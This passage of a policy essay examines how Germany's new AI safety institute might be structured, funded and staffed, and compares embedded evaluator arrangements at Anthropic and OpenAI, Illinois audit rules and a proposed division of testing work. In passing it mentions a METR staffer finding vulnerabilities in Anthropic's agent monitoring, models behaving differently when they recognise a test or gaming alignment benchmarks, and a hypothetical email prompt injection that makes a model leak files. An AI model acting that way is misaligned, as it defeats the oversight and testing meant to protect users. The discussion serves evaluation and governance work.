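### Germany starts with two regulators

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, approved an AI safety and security institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the country had promised to support such institutes. Public debate about hackers using Anthropic's Mythos model against German banks had increased interest in the idea. The institute will assess the risks of AI and work with similar institutes abroad. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute will also examine whether German law is ready for a crisis.

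The German government announced the institute's start in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now, it is a "virtual" institute without its own legal structure. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) deals with security, such as a model's ability to help hackers, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) deals with safety. Both agencies already had staff, so Germany could begin talking to the British and French institutes within a couple of months.

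This was a natural place to start because the council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, which is the BSI's job. But both bodies also enforce laws. The BNetzA is now central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and the BSI has its own powers over information security.

Pralle and colleagues explain why developers might hesitate to cooperate. A company could voluntarily show the institute an unreleased model, and the institute could find that its safeguards are weak. If staff at the BNetzA learned of this, the agency could ask the European Commission to use its AI Act powers against the company, which would have been safer not sharing the model. They suggest that the institute might avoid this by giving the two regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

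That would probably make access easier, but it could leave regulators unaware of the most important case. If the institute discovers that a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon, an official with the power to restrict that model can't act on a general statement about the state of the technology. Wählisch therefore wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when the institute must involve it. Countries with nuclear power face a similar choice about how closely to tie their experts to the regulator.

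A reasonable compromise would be confidentiality with a narrow exception for serious danger, written into law before any developer hands over a model. Some companies might still refuse, but they would at least know the terms. At present they have to guess whether an institute that starts as a scientific partner will later become a regulator. The BSI's statement that the new institute will have no regulatory tasks helps, but it would be easier to withdraw than a law.

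Germany may struggle to get access to frontier models whatever it decides. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported in June that the EU was seeking access to such models for security tests, but there was no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI. Britain had years to build relationships with these companies. The new German institute could begin with open-weight models and with specialised models, such as those that are trained on genetic sequences and might help someone design a pathogen.

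### The case for a company

Pralle and colleagues argue that the permanent institute should be a limited company (GmbH) owned solely by the federal government. They model it on SPRIND, a federal agency that funds risky inventions and has had its own law since 2023.

The main reason is pay. The highest ordinary grade for German federal employees pays roughly €70,000 to €100,000 a year, depending on experience. A rule against preferential treatment prevents many organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The law on SPRIND lets the company itself decide to exceed this limit when it has compelling reasons. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants a similar exemption for the AI institute.

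The higher salaries would cost little compared with the institute's budget, which German proposals put at between €60 million and at least €75 million a year. If it paid 50 specialists €60,000 more than the normal rate, the extra cost would be €3 million before social contributions, or 5% of the smaller budget. Public pay rules forbid such salaries, and this limits testing more than a lack of money does. If the institute saved the €3 million but couldn't hire anyone to run its tests, it would waste most of the other €57 million.

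Higher pay also has drawbacks. Colleagues from the BSI might resent working next to someone who earned twice as much. Public money still can't match the highest offers from developers, so people will keep moving between the institute and the companies it tests. This has already raised concerns in Britain, where the parliamentary committee's chair questioned in the letter how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a senior role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. A waiting period before staff join a developer would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

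The second argument is about when money can be spent. A federal body normally gets money for a particular year, so if a developer postpones a model from November to January, the money for testing it may lapse. SPRIND can carry over 30% of its annual federal allocation. Under the same rule, an institute with €60 million could keep up to €18 million for the following year. This is valuable when a single release can change the whole testing programme.

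A GmbH does not get either freedom automatically. Parliament would have to grant both, as it did for SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get similar freedoms.

Setting up the institute as a limited company (GmbH) would also reassure developers less than one might expect. As sole shareholder, the federal government could appoint the director, issue instructions and demand information. This is good for democratic control, but a minister could then ask for test results that a developer had hoped to keep from the authorities. A GmbH would help the institute hire people, but confidentiality would need separate rules.

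In July the government said it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure. It also left the site for the second phase undecided, which annoyed Saarland, as the state had offered to help with the rent. By early December the government had apparently not decided either question.

### What is left for Fraunhofer and DFKI

DFKI has come up in the debate mostly as a reason to choose one location over another. Politicians in Saarland cited its large Saarbrücken site in their campaign to host the institute, and it also has a branch in Berlin. Fraunhofer has hardly come up, even though its institute for secure information technology is in Darmstadt, another candidate.

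Fraunhofer already has one of the freedoms that Pralle and colleagues want for the new institute. A 2012 German law lets the big non-university research organisations carry money over between years. It also lets them pay scientists above the usual rates, but only with money that doesn't come from the German state. Much of that money comes from industry in Fraunhofer's case, and using it to pay the people who test industry's models would be a poor arrangement. It makes more sense to let an evaluator pay above the usual rates with state money.

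DFKI is already a GmbH, so legal form alone doesn't explain why the new institute was set up outside it. DFKI's shareholders have included Google and Microsoft, both of which develop AI models. If the new institute had moved into DFKI, it would probably have faced questions about its tests of Google's Gemini.

These are good reasons not to put the whole institute inside either organisation, but both could still have a smaller role. What role they should have depends partly on what Germany wants the institute to cover. Bitkom favours a narrow focus on national security threats from frontier models. Researchers at DFKI want it to also cover privacy, ethics and human oversight, including the use of AI in employment, healthcare and law enforcement.

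Each side would benefit from its own answer. A narrow remit would mean less scrutiny of the ordinary products Bitkom's members make, and a wide one would create work for researchers like those at DFKI. The narrow remit still seems better for a new institute with few staff, because Germany already has authorities for employment and data protection, but hardly anyone else in the country can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

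A narrow institute would need other organizations to apply its findings. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision in June and called for close links between research and practice. The association is right, though its members would also like to sell tests based on the research. If the institute finds a new way to make language models reveal private data, a hospital needs to know whether its own chatbot has the same weakness. Fraunhofer could turn the finding into a test for such products and add it to its AI Assessment Catalog, and inspection companies could then run the test for customers.

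Someone would have to pay Fraunhofer for the middle step. Britain has budgeted for something like it through its contract with NPL. A German contract of the same size would cost about €3 million a year, or roughly 5% of a €60 million budget. The German safety institute could require Fraunhofer to publish the test for anyone to use.

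## How the cases compare on customers, money, access and publication

The eight cases differ most in how an institute gets access to what it tests and in who can stop it from publishing the results.

| Case | What reached users | Main payer | Power to publish | Source of access | Main failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer | Contract research and the AI Assessment Catalog | Governments, then industry | Publishes methods, but contract records are confidential | Clients bring their own products | Little financial reason to develop tests nobody has ordered |
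| TRL and Euro NCAP | Crash tests and star ratings | Governments, later also motoring and consumer groups | Full, with every model named | Bought cars from dealers | Slow progress on protecting pedestrians |
| BRE | A large fire test for cladding | Government for research, manufacturers for tests | Weak, because clients and officials influenced what came out | Manufacturers built the walls | Misdescribed a test wall and gave no plain warning about dangerous panels |
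| Nuclear support organisations | Safety assessments for regulators | Mostly governments | IRSN could publish before a decision; the merged ASNR controls the timing | The regulator can withhold a licence | Japan's regulator did not act on a known tsunami danger |
| NIST | Reference materials, encryption standards and face recognition results | Federal government | Strong for face recognition; the White House stopped reports on AI models | Developers volunteer | Adopted a weak encryption standard from the NSA |
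| ETRI | CDMA telephony and a specification for testing AI | Government and telephone operators | Its safety institute began publishing model results in 2026 | Models already released | Builds AI models while hosting the institute that tests them |
| LNE | Measurement, product tests and certification | Commercial clients | Open in public projects such as its French-language leaderboard | Clients and public programmes | Few companies buy its AI tests |
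| Britain and Germany | Fixes to developers' safeguards, in Britain's case | Governments | Britain publishes many findings; Germany's rules are unsettled | Developers' consent or downloadable weights | No power to demand a model or a fix |

In these cases, access and publication matter more than who pays. BRE gave its vaguest warning on a government contract, while Euro NCAP kept its credibility after carmakers began paying for tests. Euro NCAP didn't need carmakers' consent to obtain cars or publish results. The British and American AI institutes have that freedom only with models that are already public. Eight cases can't establish a rule, especially as some are well known only because something went wrong.

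The successful institutes had advantages that AI safety may lack. Their clients needed the institutes' knowledge and kept much of the benefit, and the tests stayed useful for years.

### Clients who know more than the institute

Fraunhofer mostly sells knowledge to firms that have less of it. But a frontier developer has more staff and computing power than any institute that might test its models, and it knows what happened in training. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is at least 13 times the budget of the American government's testing centre.

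An outsider with fewer resources than the developer can still find something useful. One employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Insiders also don't always know the answer. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret much of the evidence.

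The best reply is that most companies using AI are not frontier developers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that awareness of the risks had grown and that more companies had guidelines and software tools for dealing with them. But staff often lacked the training and support to use these well, and the tools often did not fit the particular product. The review offers more evidence about this problem than about how to solve it, since 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. An applied institute could help by testing which kinds of support lead to changes in a product.

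Some research also fails to reach products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares academic papers with 21 AI agent products. None of the products used intent anchoring, which checks each action against the user's original request, or trust labelling, which marks how far the agent should trust each source of data. The paper lists five studies on intent anchoring and eight on trust labelling, but 13 on letting users write rules for the agent, which 14 of the products allow. These figures don't support its claim that academics study the two unused methods most.

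Still, 13 of the 35 classified papers were about methods that no product had adopted. Perhaps the methods don't work well enough, or perhaps nobody has done the tedious work of fitting them into a product. An institute could find out by trying them in a few real products. The weak commercial demand for LNE's services suggests that the companies that would benefit won't pay for such trials, so the work would need public money.

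### Benefits that go to other people

Comin and colleagues found that Fraunhofer's contracts raised clients' sales, which gave the clients a good reason to pay for the work and use it. An AI developer has less reason to pay for work that prevents its model from helping with a cyberattack, because that work mostly protects other people. Carmakers had the same problem with pedestrian safety, which mostly protects people other than the car's buyer.

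Carmakers responded to the pedestrian tests once the overall star rating and a tighter EU law covered pedestrian safety. An institute can therefore develop a good test even when the benefits go to third parties such as pedestrians, but the state probably has to pay for the test and give companies a reason to act on the result.

A subsidy will often cover the cost of a test, but not the developer's losses if a bad result is expensive. Suppose a test costs €500,000 and a bad score delays a model that would have earned €300 million that month (both figures are invented). Paying for the test would cover less than 0.2% of what the developer could lose. A hospital chatbot is an easier case, because the hospital can refuse to buy it until the supplier fixes any fault the test finds.

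### Tests that go out of date

Euro NCAP usually revises its tests every two years. AI changes faster, and AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from a METR study that compared recent growth in Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

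If a test stops being informative once models reach a certain level on the index, one that would have lasted 12 months at the old rate now lasts

12 / 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months

or between about 4 and 8 months across the interval. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the rate fell to 1.4, which would give the test almost nine months. Even that is much less time than a standards committee needs.

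But not all tests go out of date this way. NIST's face recognition results stayed useful because a lower error rate was still worth knowing about. The same should be true of a test that counts a medical chatbot's wrong answers. Tests of whether a model can do something dangerous go out of date quickly, because once most models can do it, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Evaluators of frontier models can examine the company as well as the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. An assessor can ask every six months whether a company's monitors cover all its agents, even if the company has replaced every model in the meantime.

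Apollo Research gives other reasons for testing models during development in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The drawback is that assessors need far more access than Euro NCAP, which could test a car by buying one.

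### Non-profit evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

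METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) began in August and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

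METR also used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment that a company with a veto might well have removed.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract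 work.

Transluce, another non-profit, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise from internal use. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

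Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, they may report the refusal.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics said this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, for example. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

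EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A pilot can reasonably start small, but the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain a dispute about what the two organisations had already agreed.

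Non-profits have tried to avoid depending on developers' money. METR relies on donations and took no payment for its study of Anthropic, though the company supplied free use of its models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Accenture, by contrast, will take payment from the company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support such evaluators.

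*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry to be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This is the strongest objection, because donations don't protect an evaluator from losing access. But the published disagreement and the vulnerabilities show that METR can be useful without a regulator's powers.

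Public institutes are not clearly better placed than non-profits currently. The American centre can use classified facilities, but the White House has stopped the centre's reports on models, while METR published two critical documents about Anthropic in a single day. METR also received about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, several times the centre's annual budget. A public institute has a more durable claim to access if a legislature gives it one, and it can work with secret information that a non-profit may never see. It makes sense to have both kinds of organisation, since a developer and a government are less likely to want to hide the same thing.

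### What the Illinois audits could change

An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first such state requirement. The law should create paying demand for audits, as France's rules on cash-register software did for certification. It is a stronger source of demand than the parts of the EU's AI Act that let developers assess themselves.

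The market may still be too small to support an applied institute. If, for illustration, eight developers each paid $3 million a year, several auditors might have to share the $24 million total. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $400 million a year between them. Large consulting firms can also afford to build an audit team before earning any fees, so they seem more likely than a public laboratory to win the work.

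The choice of what to audit will matter more than the choice of auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Without a better method, auditors will tend to check paperwork, and could confirm that a company followed its safety procedure without finding out whether the procedure works.

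Neither the developers nor the auditors should write the audit method alone. ETRI is editing an international standard on red teaming with a target date of December 2027, just before the audits begin, but it covers only one kind of test. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce plans to use it to report on its time at OpenAI. Reporting on those conditions would be a useful part of an audit, but it doesn't measure a model's behaviour.

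NIST is the best candidate to coordinate the rest. It has experience turning tests into procedures, and the White House's halt on model reports hasn't stopped NIST's centre from publishing methods. Non-profits and AI safety institutes would have to supply much of the content, since they have done more of this work inside developers. The first version could cover only what an auditor can verify now, such as whether any agents ran without monitoring and which requests for access the company refused. Cotra's point is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so other researchers can improve the method before the next audit.

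Illinois could also borrow from the Gujarat audit experiment and have someone repeat a random fifth of the measurements. With only eight developers, repeating a fifth of the measurements in every audit would be better than repeating one or two whole audits a year.

### Dividing the work

No single type of body did well at everything in these cases, and BRE's history is a warning against giving one organisation every role. The evidence favours a division like this:

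| Task | Most suitable body | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | AI safety institute, with non-profit evaluators as a second check | Access guaranteed by law, and a public record of refused requests |
| Method development | Applied research institute, in publicly funded projects with developers and users | Open publication of the method, and no competing model of its own |
| Standards | Public measurement laboratory, working through international committees | Enough experts to reject bad advice, and a record of who proposed what |
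| Routine testing | Several accredited laboratories, public or private | A central pool that assigns and pays them, with random repeat tests |
| Advice to government | AI safety institute | A right to publish, and a duty on a named official to reply |

Suppose an AI safety institute is testing an unreleased model and finds that text hidden in an email can make the model send out private files. The institute tells the developer, which repairs that model. But hospitals already use other models to sort their email, and the institute doesn't have the staff to test them all.

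An applied institute such as Fraunhofer could develop a test for them with a few hospitals and software suppliers. A subsidised joint project suits this better than an ordinary contract, since the test will probably change during development. The applied institute would publish the procedure but keep some of the hidden messages secret, so that suppliers can't train their products to recognise them.

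A measurement laboratory then asks three other laboratories to test the same product using its procedure. If they report that the product leaks files in 4%, 5% and 15% of attempts, the procedure isn't ready, and the measurement laboratory has to find out what the third one did differently. Once the results agree, the measurement laboratory can propose the procedure as a standard. It should leave the pass mark to the health regulator, since the people who design a test shouldn't also decide how much risk patients must accept.

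Hospitals can now require the test when they buy software. The suppliers pay into a pool, which assigns each product to an accredited laboratory. If the laboratories test 200 products a year and a public body repeats 20 of the tests at random, a laboratory that wrongly passes ten products has about a two-in-three chance of having at least one rechecked. Repeating a tenth of the tests is cheaper than repeating a fifth, as in Gujarat.

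Meanwhile, the safety institute should tell the health minister plainly that hospitals are at risk, without waiting for the standard. It can publish the warning but withhold the text of the attack. The minister would then have perhaps 30 days to reply.
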